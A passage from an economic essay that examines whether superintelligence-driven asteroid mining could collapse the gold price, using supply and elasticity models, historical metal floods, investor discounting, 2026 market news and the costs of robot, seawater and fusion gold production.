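The factories would also need materials that a metallic asteroid lacks, such as carbon for plastics and silicon for chips and solar cells. They could get some of these from other asteroids, but the extra flights would take several months each, which doesn't fit well with a three-month doubling time. Importing the difficult parts from Earth would help, but even if these made up only 5% of the mass, they would weigh 500,000 tonnes, or 68 times what SpaceX has launched since 2023.

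A small cargo of asteroid gold could therefore reach Earth in the early 2030s if superintelligence arrives on Aschenbrenner's schedule and very little goes wrong. Asteroid mining probably wouldn't match the output of today's gold mines until the late 2030s or the 2040s, even with factories that copy themselves.

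## How new supply would change the gold price

If asteroid mines delivered gold, how far the price fell would depend on how much gold people already own. They own almost all the gold ever mined, because few people throw gold away. Sellers of asteroid gold would have to compete with these owners for buyers.

### The stock and the yearly supply

The usual statistics come from the World Gold Council, a trade body for gold miners. Its *Demand and supply* puts the above-ground stock at 224,200 tonnes at the end of September 2026, worth about $30 trillion. Mines produced about 3,925 tonnes over the previous twelve months. That total combines figures for the first three of those quarters, from the council's *Gold Demand Trends Q2 2026* (2026), with 1,071 tonnes for July to September, a third-quarter record, from Christensen (2026), *Gold demand remains near record highs as central bank buying surges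 42%*. The total is higher than the usual round figure of 3,600 tonnes, partly because the council has revised its recent estimates upward.

| Use | Stock, end of September 2026 (tonnes) | Purchases in the previous 12 months (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jewellery | 98,700 | 1,320 |
| Bars and coins | 48,100 | 1,480 |
| Central banks | 39,300 | 875 |
| Exchange-traded funds | 4,300 | 404 |
| Technology, private trading and other | 33,800 | 1,144 |
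| Total | 224,200 | 5,223 |

Purchases exceed mine production because they include about 1,380 tonnes of recycled gold.

Mines therefore add about 1.75% to the stock each year. At the current rate of production, they would take 57 years to double it. Technology uses only 329 tonnes a year, about 6% of purchases, and people buy most of the rest to wear or keep. The price depends mainly on how much of their wealth these people want to hold as gold.

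Gold averaged $4,262 an ounce in the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *世界黄金协会发布的2026年三季度《全球黄金需求趋势》报告* (2026), and had fallen below $4,000 by early November. At $4,000 an ounce, a gram costs about $129.

### Lowering the price by dilution

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people want when the price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, it gives a simple rule for a larger stock:

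new price / old price = (new stock / old stock)^(1 / elasticity)

An elasticity of −1 is a natural starting point for gold. It means people want to hold a fixed dollar value of gold, however many grams that buys. If they always want to hold $30 trillion of it, doubling the stock halves the price.

If asteroid mines matched the output of today's mines for five years, total production would double over that period. The stock would then be about 263,000 tonnes instead of 244,000, or 8% larger. At an elasticity of −1, the price would be about 7% lower. The extra gold, nearly 20,000 tonnes, is slightly more than the lower estimate of all the gold in the asteroid 1986 DA.

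For the price to fall by 90%, the stock would have to grow tenfold. That would take about two million more tonnes, or more than 500 years of mine production. The gold in the Earth's known deposits would not be enough. The World Gold Council counts about 61,000 tonnes of reserves, which miners could extract at a profit, and 114,400 tonnes of less certain resources. If all of it were added to the stock at once and at no cost, the price would fall by about 44%.

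The elasticity makes a large difference to these figures.

| Elasticity | Price change if the stock is 8% larger | Extra gold needed to halve the price | Extra gold needed for a 90% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | −18% | 72,000 tonnes | 339,000 tonnes |
| −1 | −7% | 224,000 tonnes | 2 million tonnes |
| −2 | −4% | 673,000 tonnes | 22 million tonnes |

Even in the top row, a 90% fall takes more new gold than people have mined in all of history.

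The −0.4 comes from a World Gold Council study of consumer demand in India from 1990 to 2020, which found that a 1% higher price in rupees reduced demand by 0.4% over the long run. Buyers respond more strongly to sudden changes, and the trade publication Indian Jeweller reports that a 1% fall within a year raises demand by 1.2%. *Elasticities of Gold Demand* (Immanuvel and Lazar, 2021), which covers India, the United States, Europe and Japan from 2000 to 2017, also found that higher prices reduce demand for gold in the long run.

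Recent jewellery sales fit an elasticity close to −1. In the third quarter of 2026, the average price was 23% higher than a year earlier, and people bought 17% less jewellery by weight, so they spent almost the same amount. These changes give an elasticity of about −0.9.

Investors don't behave like this. The average price rose by 44% in 2025, and investment purchases rose by 84%, according to the World Gold Council's *Groundbreaking year for gold*. Many people apparently bought because the price was rising. If they also sell when it falls, new supply could start a much larger drop than the formula predicts.

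Another problem is that these measurements all describe how much gold people buy in a year, but the formula for the whole stock depends on how much they want to own. Nobody has a good estimate of that, so −1 is only a reasonable guess.

### Yearly sales and a richer world

Kargel's formula, which Sanchez and colleagues used to value 1986 DA, gives a much larger fall because it depends only on yearly production. Doubling production multiplies the price by 2^−0.6, which lowers it by 34%. The short-term Indian elasticity gives a similar fall. Buyers would have to take about 75% more gold each year than they do now, which at an elasticity of −1.2 would require the price to fall by 37%.

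A fall of that size could happen at first, but it would probably not last if the extra supply were temporary. Investors who expected the price to recover would buy the cheap gold and store it, which costs very little. Some existing owners would also stop selling. A complete stop to recycling would offset about a third of the asteroid gold.

Central banks might help too. Christensen reports that they bought 42% more gold in the third quarter than a year earlier, as the price came down from its peak at the start of the year. (The World Gold Council warns that this doesn't guarantee a minimum price.)

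Economic growth might affect the gold price more than new supply would. In the World Gold Council's Indian study, demand for gold rose by 0.9% for each 1% rise in income per person. If that held everywhere and incomes grew by 9% a year in an AI boom, demand would grow by about 8% a year. Doubled production would add only 3.5% a year to the stock, so the price would rise. Indian jewellery buyers may be a poor model for the investors of the 2030s, who could prefer shares in AI companies, and high interest rates would also reduce demand for gold. Still, a forecast of the gold price should account for rising incomes as well as new supply.

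Harvard International Review's *Economics of the Stars* describes a widely repeated result that seems to contradict all this. In a simulation at Tel Aviv University, a single shipment of minerals from space halved the price of gold. At an elasticity of −1, halving the price would take a shipment containing as much gold as people have mined so far. Panic among gold owners would explain such a fall better than the added metal itself.

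### When anyone can make more

Dilution would collapse the gold price slowly. The other way it could collapse is if anyone with the right machines could produce gold cheaply and in any quantity. Under competition, the price would then tend towards gold's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. As long as gold sold for more than that, producers could profit by making more, and the extra supply would push the price down.

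For this to happen to gold, asteroid mines must be able to deliver it for much less than today's price:

delivered cost per gram = cost of processing a tonne / grams recovered per tonne + cost of the flight home per gram

For the price to fall by 90%, from $129 a gram to about $13, asteroid gold has to cost no more than about $13 a gram to mine and deliver. Asteroid metal contains about one gram of gold per tonne, so a company would have about $13 per tonne to cover processing, the machines, their journey and the failures.

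Mines on Earth spend far more than that. Their average all-in sustaining cost reached a record $1,930 an ounce, or about $62 a gram, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the World Gold Council's *APAC Gold Market Insights*. This measure covers running a mine and keeping it going, but not building new ones. A mine with average costs and one gram of gold per tonne of ore therefore spends about $62 on each tonne, even with roads, air and mechanics close by.

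Asteroid mines that use machines launched from Earth probably can't collapse the price of gold. Even if sending a kilogram of machinery to an asteroid costs only $220, transport alone would cost about $120 per gram of gold recovered, or $3,750 an ounce. Competition between such mines could therefore lower today's price by only about 6%.

Machinery that worked ten times as fast would bring this cost down to $375 an ounce, but it would probably need too much power. A more promising option is to have robots build most of the machinery in space. The machinery might then cost very little, although using the robots to build it would still mean giving up the income their other work could bring in.

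Cheap robots would also work on Earth, which might make asteroid mining unnecessary. Rock counts as a gold reserve only if miners can extract the gold at a profit, so lower costs would increase reserves on Earth. If robots can process a tonne of asteroid rock for $13, they can probably process a tonne of rock in Nevada for less. The price of gold might then fall without any asteroid mining, which isn't what Aschenbrenner predicted.

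### A model of the platinum market

Economists have written little about how asteroid metals would affect prices. In *Prospects for Mining Asteroids*, Dahl, Gilbert and Lange (2019) knew of no paper that had carefully modelled the effect on Earth's metal markets. So they modelled new firms entering the market and simulated the prices those firms would face.

The most detailed account of how a price might collapse is about platinum-group metals. In *Will AstroForge Collapse the PGM Market?*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) conclude that the market would collapse, but only after asteroid mines had replaced practically all the mines on Earth. Their model has three kinds of supplier: costly mines in places such as the United States, cheaper mines in South Africa and Russia, and asteroid mines, which are the cheapest.

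At first, asteroid miners sell at the old price and make enormous profits, because the market still needs gold from Earth and the price has to cover the cost of mining it. These profits attract investment, and asteroid production grows exponentially. Once production is large enough to lower the price, American mines lose sales, followed by mines in South Africa and Russia. The falling price also slows investment in new asteroid mines, and it settles a little above the cost of asteroid mining.

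Nachtrieb and Smith sketch the stages with a simple formula:

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

The gross margin is the share of the price left after costs.

| Stage | Average cost per tonne | Gross margin | Price per tonne | Yearly profit of all miners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All mines on Earth | $54 million | 10% | $60 million | $2.4 billion |
| Peak of the rush | $12 million | 80% | $60 million | $19.2 billion |
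| All mines in space | $10 million | 10% | $11 million | $0.4 billion |

The final price is 82% lower than the first, which is a collapse. But the drop follows almost directly from the cost Nachtrieb and Smith assume for asteroid mining, and that cost relies on AstroForge's claim of an 85% margin. They also assume that asteroid metal contains 100 to 187 grams of platinum-group metals per tonne, whereas the median iron meteorite in the Cannon study contains about 41.

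Their numbers look much worse for gold. If a tonne of asteroid metal contains 100 grams of platinum-group metals and each gram costs $10 to produce, each tonne costs the company $1,000. Gold from a tonne containing one gram of it would then cost $1,000 a gram to produce, or about $31,000 an ounce, almost eight times today's price.

A platinum mine could still sell gold cheaply as a by-product, because platinum sales would already have covered the cost of mining, but it wouldn't produce much. Producing 400 tonnes of platinum-group metals a year, the output in the sketch, takes about 10 million tonnes of median iron. That iron contains only about 10 tonnes of gold, which is what gold mines on Earth produce in a day.

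The model also leaves out the large existing stock of gold. If asteroid gold cost $400 an ounce and the elasticity were −1, people would want to own ten times as much gold as they do now. Miners would have to produce another two million tonnes to meet that demand, unless owners saw the supply coming and sold early. If mine production started at today's level and doubled every year, that would take eight or nine years. It would also use up the metal of more than 60 asteroids like 1986 DA. There are probably fewer metallic asteroids of that size near Earth, so miners would have to turn to stony asteroids or the main belt.

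In *Mining in space could spur sustainable growth*, Fleming, Lange and colleagues (2023) model what would happen if launch costs, which fell by a factor of 20 in a decade, kept falling. They find that space could become the main source of precious metals in 30 to 40 years, or around 2053 to 2063. A superintelligence might shorten that considerably, but it would still be very hard for space mining to collapse the gold price in the early 2030s.

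### Why miners might hold back

A falling price removes the reason to mine. If asteroid gold costs $2,000 an ounce to deliver, companies will stop building mines for it when the price falls to nearly $2,000, however much gold is left in the asteroids. A company that expects the price to fall that far may never build the first mine.

Hein and colleagues studied asteroid mining for platinum. In their model, a single company borrows at 10% interest to develop its spacecraft and then chooses how many missions to fly each year. More missions bring back more platinum but lower its price. The result depends heavily on how much production on Earth falls for each kilogram that arrives from space. If it falls by a whole kilogram, total supply stays the same, the price holds and the company breaks even within a year. Hein and colleagues think a fall of 0.4 or 0.6 kilograms is more likely, in which case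 the company usually loses money.

Gold mines on Earth would be slower to cut production. With the price near $4,000 an ounce and average costs at $1,930, the price could halve before the average mine lost money on its daily operations. The first asteroid gold would therefore mostly add to the total supply rather than replace gold mined on Earth.

A company that controlled all the asteroid gold would deliberately sell less than it could. Each extra tonne lowers the price of everything it sells that year, so it stops while gold is still worth more than it costs to produce. At an elasticity of −1, and if the company can sell all its gold at one price, the most profitable price is

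price = √(today's price × delivered cost)

This follows from setting the income from one more tonne, minus the income lost on all the others, equal to the cost of that tonne. The table starts from a gold price of $4,000 an ounce.

| Delivered cost per ounce | Price with many competing miners | Price with a single seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,750 | $3,750 (−6%) | $3,870 (−3%) |
| $2,000 | $2,000 (−50%) | $2,830 (−29%) |
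| $400 | $400 (−90%) | $1,260 (−68%) |
| $40 | $40 (−99%) | $400 (−90%) |

So a single seller would lower the price by 90% only if its gold cost about $40 an ounce, a hundredth of today's price.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would struggle to keep its price high. Because gold lasts, buyers may expect the seller to sell more later at a lower price. If they wait, the seller has to lower the price now. De Beers avoided this for most of the twentieth century by convincing buyers that it would keep diamonds scarce, but it had few rivals. An asteroid miner might soon have many, because competitors with similar robots could mine other asteroids.

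Gold that is cheap to obtain lowers the price only if its owners are willing to sell it. Governments already hold such gold. Henderson, Irons and colleagues pointed out in *Can Government Gold Be Put to Better Use?* (1997) that taking gold from a vault costs nothing, while mining it cost about $300 an ounce at the time. They considered it wasteful to mine more while governments kept so much in vaults. Central banks now hold ten years' worth of mine production and are buying more. In 1999, when some were selling, a group of European central banks agreed to limit their sales to about 400 tonnes a year, and the gold price rose by about a fifth within two weeks.

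### Earlier floods of metal

New sources have flooded the market for precious metals several times. The figures for the older episodes are rough. Under the gold standard, governments fixed gold's price in money, so a surplus of gold raised the prices of everything else instead.

| Episode | New supply | Fall in the metal's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish American silver, 1500s to mid-1600s | About 17,000 tonnes shipped to Spain | About a third against gold |
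| Gold rushes, from 1848 | World output from about 55 to 200 tonnes a year | 9% to 15% against goods by 1863 |
| Cyanide process, from 1887 | World output from under 200 to about 700 tonnes a year | About 30% against goods, 1896–1914 |
| Aluminium, from 1886 | From a few tonnes a year to thousands | More than 90% in money by 1893 |

The silver Spain imported from the Americas is the best test of how new supply dilutes a metal's value. Europe had about 37,500 tonnes of silver in 1500, by one estimate, so the official shipments added about 45%. At an elasticity of −1, silver should have lost about 31% of its value. In Spain, an ounce of gold bought about 10 ounces of silver in the 1490s and about 15 in the 1640s, so silver lost about a third of its value against gold. The close match may be partly coincidence, because the 45% leaves out smuggled silver and doesn't subtract the large amount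 that merchants sent on to Asia.

Silver fell much further against goods. Spanish prices roughly quadrupled during the sixteenth century, partly because a growing population needed more food, so silver lost about three-quarters of its buying power. That loss is large enough to call a collapse, but it took a century, at about 1.4% a year.

The gold rushes in California and Australia nearly quadrupled the world's gold output within a few years, a larger jump than the doubling in the example above. The English economist William Stanley Jevons estimated in 1863 that gold had lost at least 9% of its value, and more likely 15%. The fall was much smaller than people at the time had feared, because the new gold was small compared with the existing stock and growing trade needed more money.

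The cyanide process is closer to what AI might do, because it was a new technology rather than a new place to dig. Chemists in Glasgow patented it in 1887. It recovered most of the gold that older methods left behind in South African ore, and made poor ore worth mining in many other countries. Prices in the United States rose 40% to 50% between 1896 and 1914, so gold lost about 30% of its buying power.

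Only the price of aluminium collapsed in the way the letter predicts for gold. Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but it was once a luxury because chemists had no cheap way to separate it from oxygen. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could do it by passing electricity through a molten mixture. Aluminium had cost around $12 a pound, and by 1893 it cost 78 cents.

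Aluminium had no large stock in vaults and jewellery boxes to slow the fall in its price, and its ore is often a quarter metal or more. Hall's company held the American patent and could have kept the price high, but it made more money by selling cheap aluminium for pans, cables and later aircraft. A lower price would create fewer new uses for gold. At $400 an ounce, gold would still cost roughly a thousand times as much as copper, so asteroid miners would have to sell most of their two million tonnes to people who wanted jewellery or a safe place for their savings.

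## What the prediction means for someone holding gold now

Gold owners could lose money long before the first cargo lands. If enough people were convinced that the price would collapse in 2033, nobody would pay the full price in 2032. People who foresaw that would refuse to pay it in 2031, and so on back to the present.

An investor who only cares about selling the gold later will pay at most

price today = expected future price / (1 + r)^years

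The expected future price is the average of the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, and r is the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere. If everyone knew that gold would cost $400 an ounce at the end of 2033, and r was 5%, investors would pay about $284 an ounce now.

### A 20% chance of a 90% fall

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that gold will lose 90% of its price, and an 80% chance that nothing unusual will happen. For every $100 that gold would otherwise have cost, the expected future price is

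0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $10 = $82

Today's price would therefore fall by 18%, or about $680 an ounce from the 8 December 2026 price of about $3,779. In other cases, today's percentage drop equals the chance of the predicted fall multiplied by its size.

| Chance of the fall | Price change today for a 50% fall | Price change today for a 90% fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.5% | −0.9% |
| 5% | −2.5% | −4.5% |
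| 20% | −10% | −18% |
| 50% | −25% | −45% |

The date of the collapse doesn't affect how much the prediction lowers today's gold price. A 20% chance of a collapse in 2043 lowers it by as much as a 20% chance in 2033, because gold pays no income and the investor's whole return comes from the sale. The date does matter for a rented house, because the owner collects rent until the collapse. If the rent is 5% of the price each year and r is 5%, the first seven years of rent make up about 29% of the house's value. A collapse at the end of 2033 wouldn't affect that rent, so the same 20% chance would lower the price of the house by only 13%.

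The 18% discount applies only if investors had not already allowed for the risk and all agree on the 20%. If only some believed it, those investors would sell to the others and the price would fall less. The calculation also leaves out the pleasure people get from wearing gold and its value to central banks in emergencies. If those benefits are worth 2% of the price each year, they work like rent and reduce the discount to about 16%. Cautious investors might want a larger discount, since after an 18% drop they would face an 88% loss if the prediction came true and only a 22% gain if it didn't.

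A 90% fall would take so much metal that a 20% chance of one in the early 2030s looks far too high. At a 2% chance, the discount would be $68 an ounce, which is smaller than gold's ordinary price movements. *Gold SWOT* (Holmes, 2026) reports that gold rose 3.91% in the week to 4 December.

### Gold in 2025 and 2026

Gold rose from about $2,600 an ounce at the start of 2025 to about $4,300 at the end. Central banks were buying heavily, interest rates were falling, and investors worried about American tariffs and debt. The price passed $5,000 for the first time in January 2026, but has since lost much of that gain.

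After a brief recovery to more than $4,600 in August, gold fell 6.2% in September, 6.8% in October and 6% in November. These figures come from the research firm Metals Focus, quoted by Christensen (2026) in *Gold price could struggle for another 3-6 months*. In November, gold reached $3,427, its lowest price in 15 months. The three monthly falls compound to almost 18%, the same as in the example above, and can be explained without asteroid mining.

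Higher interest rates were the main cause. An investor who holds gold gives up the income from bonds, and the ten-year US government bond yielded about 5.06% on 2 December (Kitco News, *Gold gains $54, silver jumps over 3% despite rising yields*, 2026). Traders saw a 93% chance that the US central bank would raise its rate by another quarter point on 9 December (Sans, *Gold steady ahead of Fed rate call, US inflation data*, 2026). Higher rates also strengthened the dollar, which makes gold more expensive for buyers with other currencies.

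Tension in the Middle East raised energy prices, which fed inflation and made further rate increases more likely. Metals Focus thinks this hurt gold more than its reputation as a safe haven helped. Growing doubts about the AI boom also helped to lower the gold price in November, when investors sold gold to cover losses on technology shares, according to an analyst quoted in Christensen's *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* (2026).

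Central banks, by contrast, bought an estimated 321 tonnes of gold in the third quarter, the most in nearly two years, according to Metals Focus. *China extends gold-buying streak to 25 months* (Christensen, 2026) reports that China's central bank bought about 20 tonnes in November, its 25th month of purchases in a row, and officially holds 2,455 tonnes. Analysts at the Canadian bank BMO believe it actually holds about 5,200 tonnes. They expect China to need another 2,500 to 3,000 tonnes over two to five years to match the United States.

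Central banks keep gold for decades, so a price collapse in the 2030s should worry them more than most owners, but they are still buying it.

### Did gold react to the letter?

There is no sign that the letter affected the price of gold. Press coverage of its forecasts spread around 30 November. Gold stood at about $3,606 an ounce at the end of 1 December and rose almost 5% over the next week. Market reports from those days attribute the movements to American employment figures, interest rates and the dollar. Gold often moves by 1% or more in a day, so a small reaction could have gone unnoticed, but an 18% fall would have been noticed.

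Platinum and palladium provide a better test because asteroid mining threatens their prices far more than gold's. Anyone who took the threat seriously should have sold them first. Investors had also received a more detailed warning about two weeks before the date of the letter, when Tomaswick (2026) publicised Nachtrieb and Smith's model in *Asteroid Mining Will Crash the Platinum Market*. But in the week to 4 December platinum rose 3.74%, nearly as much as gold, and palladium rose 8.70%. Holmes attributes palladium's rise to weak employment data, amplified by traders closing their bets against the metal. One week of prices is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors were preparing for a large supply of metal from asteroids.

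Traders don't seem to believe the earlier steps of the argument either. According to 凤凰AI研究院, bets on the prediction market Polymarket implied that an H100 chip would rent for $2.16 an hour in December 2028, far below the hundreds of dollars Aschenbrenner expects. People who expect computing to get cheaper are unlikely to be selling gold because of what superintelligence might do to its price.

### What forecasters expect

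The Swiss bank UBS expects gold to recover, averaging $4,600 in 2027 and reaching $5,000 at the end of that year, with a long-term price of about $4,000 (Hoffman, 2026, *Gold’s ‘disappointing year’ prompts UBS to cut year-end price forecast to $4,250/oz*). UBS published the $4,250 forecast for the end of 2026 on 1 December, so gold would have had to rise by about 18% in a month to reach it. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the bank's figures for later years.

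TD Securities projects that gold will trade above $5,000 late in the year, presumably 2027. Metals Focus expects another three to six difficult months but remains optimistic about the long term. An analyst at the trading firm FOREX.com sees a risk that gold will first fall into the low $3,000s.

The World Gold Council publishes scenarios instead of a single forecast. In December 2025, its scenarios for the gold price in 2026 ranged from a 15% to 30% rise in a severe economic downturn to a 5% to 20% fall if growth and interest rates picked up. The second scenario roughly happened, and gold is now about 10% cheaper than it was then.

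None of these forecasts appears to allow for asteroid supply. The analysts cite interest rates, the dollar, government debt and purchases by central banks and investors. Most of the forecasts also end before anyone could mine an asteroid, so leaving out asteroid supply is reasonable. The exception is UBS's long-term price of $4,000, which a 20% chance of a 90% fall would reduce to an expected $3,280.

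That long-term price already looks low to someone who holds gold only as an investment. Money that earns 5.06% a year grows by about 41% in seven years, so gold would have to cost about $5,340 at the end of 2033 to do as well. An investor who expected only $4,000 by then could pay at most about $2,830 today and still earn that return. People who pay nearly $1,000 more must expect a higher price or value gold as insurance.

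### Interest rates against fear

For gold, the real interest rate matters more than the headline rate, because inflation tends to raise gold's dollar price too. American consumers expect long-run inflation of 3.2% a year, according to a survey reported in Hoffman's *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7* (2026). If they are right, a bond yielding 5.06% earns a bit less than 2% a year after inflation.

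An AI boom might push real rates much higher, as the argument about bonds suggests. Suppose they rose from 2% to 7%, and investors still expected gold to have the same buying power at the end of 2033. Gold's price today would then fall by

1 − (1.02 / 1.07)^7 = 28%

That is a bigger loss than a 20% chance of the asteroid collapse would cause, and it could happen without any asteroid mining. A gold holder who expects the boom Aschenbrenner predicts therefore has more reason to worry about interest rates than about asteroids.

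In practice, gold doesn't follow real rates so closely. The real yield on ten-year US bonds rose by about 2.5 percentage points in 2022, and gold ended the year almost where it began. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes that year, which probably offset much of the effect of higher rates.

Inflation could raise the price of gold if central banks responded slowly. In the 1970s American inflation was often higher than interest rates, and gold went from $35 an ounce to a peak of $850. In 2026 the US central bank raised rates instead, and gold fell. The race to build data centres and power stations could push prices up for years before cheap robot labour brought them down, so the value of an owner's gold could depend heavily on how central banks respond.

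Upheaval from AI might also lead people to buy gold, though perhaps not immediately. During the 2008 financial crisis, gold fell from about $1,000 an ounce in March to around $700 in the autumn because investors needed cash. Less than three years later it cost about $1,900. An AI crash could follow the same pattern, with investors forced to sell gold at first and buying it for safety later.

Some of the new buyers might be cryptocurrency investors. Holmes argues that quantum computers may threaten the cryptography that protects Bitcoin, while a gold bar needs no digital security. Metals Focus also expects growing government deficits to drive demand for gold for years.

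A small shift of wealth into gold would outweigh the asteroid discount. All the gold above ground is worth about $27 trillion at the price of 8 December. By the letter's estimate, AI may destroy $500 trillion of wealth. If the owners of that wealth moved 1% of it into gold before it lost its value, people would want to hold $5 trillion more gold, and the price would rise by about 18%.

### Musk's two replies

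Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, replied to the letter twice on X at the end of November, 凤凰AI研究院 reports. In his first reply, he joked that the fund, Situational Awareness, should change its name to admit that it lacked situational awareness, and added that he knew about hubris from experience.

Musk was kinder a few hours later. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence and robots will far surpass everything humans do, but wrote that timing matters enormously when investing on an exponential curve with such violent swings. Musk has a stake in the argument, because the letter names Tesla and SpaceX among the companies that could lose most of their value.

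His point about timing fits the fund's forced sale in July, right before the market recovered (*Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, The Decoder).

Timing is at least as hard with gold. An investor convinced at the start of 2025 that asteroid mining would collapse the price of gold in the early 2030s might have sold borrowed gold at $2,600 an ounce. Buying it back a year later would have cost more than $5,000 an ounce, a loss of over 90% of the sale price. The prediction might still come true, but the lenders would probably have demanded repayment long before then. An owner who sold their own gold at $2,600 would have lost nothing but missed the chance to sell for almost twice as much.

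Owners who wait for clear evidence risk selling too late. The launch of a prospecting spacecraft would give them some warning, but they would all get it at the same time. The price would then fall on news that the spacecraft had found rich metal, years before any of it reached Earth.

Musk's advice on saving goes further than the letter. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions* that Musk wrote in October that superintelligent abundance makes it pointless to save for the distant future. If he is right, it hardly matters whether a pensioner's gold keeps its price. Dellinger doubts that Musk believes his own claim, because Musk went to court over a pay package worth $139 billion.

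### Has the fund bet against gold?

Landymore asks whether Aschenbrenner will put money behind his predictions. There is no sign in his fund's reported holdings that he has done so for gold. At the end of September, the fund's three largest disclosed positions in listed securities were $440.7 million of shares in the computing company Sharon AI, $389.2 million of options that gain value if Bloom Energy's shares rise, and $332.6 million of similar options on Nebius.

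The fund may still have a position against gold. Those figures come from a quarterly filing that large investment managers make to the US markets regulator, and the filing leaves out short sales, futures contracts and bullion. Even with short selling suspended, the fund could bet against gold with options.

Aschenbrenner could believe the gold passage and still have no interest in betting against gold. If gold were certain to fall by 90% by the end of 2033, an investor who sold it short without leverage would make 90% in seven years, or about 9.6% a year before interest. By comparison, the fund's investment in Anthropic has grown almost fifteenfold since early 2025.

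## What cheap robot labour does to other materials, property and art

Aschenbrenner's forecast for gold applies a more general idea about prices. Buyers rarely pay much more for an asset than it would cost to produce an equivalent today (its replacement cost), unless producing one is impossible or takes too long. If robots make production cheap, the price of anything they can reproduce should fall towards its lower replacement cost, while assets they can't reproduce may keep or gain value.

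Cheaper production has already lowered the price of diamonds. Lab-grown diamonds are chemically the same as mined ones, and their price fell by roughly three-quarters in the first half of the 2020s as manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. The price of mined diamonds fell much less, so some buyers evidently still pay extra for them. Gold from Earth would not earn a similar premium over asteroid gold, because refiners melt gold from different sources together and buyers would not care where it came from.

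Time matters too. An owner can earn unusually high income from a scarce asset until copies of it appear. Ignoring interest, a buyer should pay at most

price = replacement cost when copies arrive + extra income until then

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to copy and earns $40 million a year more than it would if such buildings were plentiful. If a copy takes three years to build, the existing data centre is worth $220 million. If robots also halve the cost of a copy in that time, it is worth $170 million.

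The letter treats companies the same way. According to 虎嗅, it predicts that the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC will earn back its market value several times over before factories designed by superintelligence replace it. The letter also treats Elon Musk's ability as a manager as reproducible. 格隆汇 reports that Aschenbrenner expects AI managers to outperform the best human ones, which would remove much of the reason investors pay extra for Tesla and SpaceX. Gold is in a worse position than TSMC because it earns its owner nothing before new supply arrives.

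### Mining gold on Earth with robots

If robots can mine asteroids, they can also mine the Earth. The table breaks down the average mine's all-in sustaining cost of $1,930 an ounce. The split varies a lot between mines, so the first column of figures is only a rough guide. The second assumes that robots replace 90% of the labour at the mine. The third assumes that robots also cut the cost of supplies and machinery by 60% and the cost of energy by half.

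| Cost per ounce | Now | Robots at the mine | Robots throughout the economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers and contractors | $680 | $70 | $70 |
| Replacement machinery, new pits and tunnels | $400 | $400 | $160 |
| Explosives, chemicals, steel and other supplies | $350 | $350 | $140 |
| Fuel and electricity | $250 | $250 | $125 |
| Royalties | $180 | $180 | $25 |
| Exploration and offices | $70 | $70 | $30 |
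| Total | $1,930 | $1,320 | $550 |

Royalties are usually a share of the gold price, so the last column assumes that the price has fallen too.

Replacing the miners therefore saves only about a third. The larger saving comes when robots also make the trucks, the steel and the power stations.

Experience with automated gold mines has so far been less encouraging. Newmont has run driverless trucks at its Boddington mine in Australia since 2021. At Syama in Mali, Resolute Mining built an underground gold mine around automated machines and in 2018 forecast a cost of $746 an ounce. By 2023 the company's average cost was close to twice that. Inflation explains some of the difference, but automation clearly didn't make the gold cheap to produce.

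Even if mining gold cost only $550 an ounce, the price would not fall to $550 quickly. Gold already sells for about twice what the average mine spends to produce it, and the gap persists because good ore is hard to find and a new mine often takes more than 15 years to open. Lower costs would at first mostly raise miners' profits.

Suppose robots overcame these delays and tripled mine production from 2031 to 2040. The above-ground stock would then be about 28% larger than if production stayed at today's rate, and at an elasticity of −1 the price would be about 22% lower. The robots would have dug up nearly 118,000 tonnes in ten years, almost double today's reserves.

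Cheaper mining would make poorer rock worth mining, but lowering the gold price much this way would mean processing enormous amounts of it. A 90% fall in the price would require about two million tonnes of new gold. If the rock held 0.1 grams of gold per tonne, a tenth of the grade at many open-pit mines, miners would have to process 20 trillion tonnes of it. That is about 200 times the mass of everything people now extract from the Earth in a year, including sand, coal and crops.

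Ordinary rock contains too little gold to pay for the electricity needed to grind it. A tonne of average crust contains perhaps 0.004 grams of gold, worth about 48 cents. Grinding that tonne to powder takes around 15 kilowatt-hours, which costs 75 cents at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the gold price fell by 90%, electricity would have to cost less than a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour for the gold to cover the grinding alone.

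### Gold from seawater and mercury

The chemist Fritz Haber spent much of the 1920s trying to extract gold from seawater to pay Germany's war reparations. He gave up after finding about a thousandth of the gold that earlier analyses had suggested. Modern measurements are hundreds of times lower than his, at about one gram of gold in 100 million tonnes of water.

Robots can do little to make extracting gold from seawater profitable, because the gold is so dilute. A gram of gold sells for about $120, but 100 million tonnes of seawater contain only one gram. Lifting that much water by one metre takes about 272,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $13,600 at 5 cents each. Engineers could avoid pumping by hanging absorbent material in ocean currents, as they have proposed for uranium. But seawater contains about 300,000 times as much uranium as gold, and nobody extracts even the uranium commercially.

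By modern estimates of the concentration, the oceans contain about 14,000 tonnes of gold, not the 20 million tonnes of an old estimate that still circulates. Extracting all of it would lower the price by about 6% at an elasticity of −1.

Making gold is physically possible, and a more interesting idea. In 2025 Marathon Fusion, a start-up in San Francisco, proposed doing it in a fusion power plant, which would get its energy from joining hydrogen nuclei. The reaction releases fast neutrons. When one of them hits an atom of mercury-198, it can knock out another neutron, and the resulting mercury-197 decays into ordinary gold:

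neutron + mercury-198 → mercury-197 + 2 neutrons

mercury-197 → gold-197 (half of it within about 64 hours)

Marathon calculates that a plant generating one gigawatt of electricity could also make up to five tonnes of gold a year. At today's price, the gold would be worth about $600 million, more than the roughly $400 million the plant might earn from electricity. The plant also needs spare neutrons to make its fuel, and the reaction that makes the gold produces two neutrons for each one it uses.

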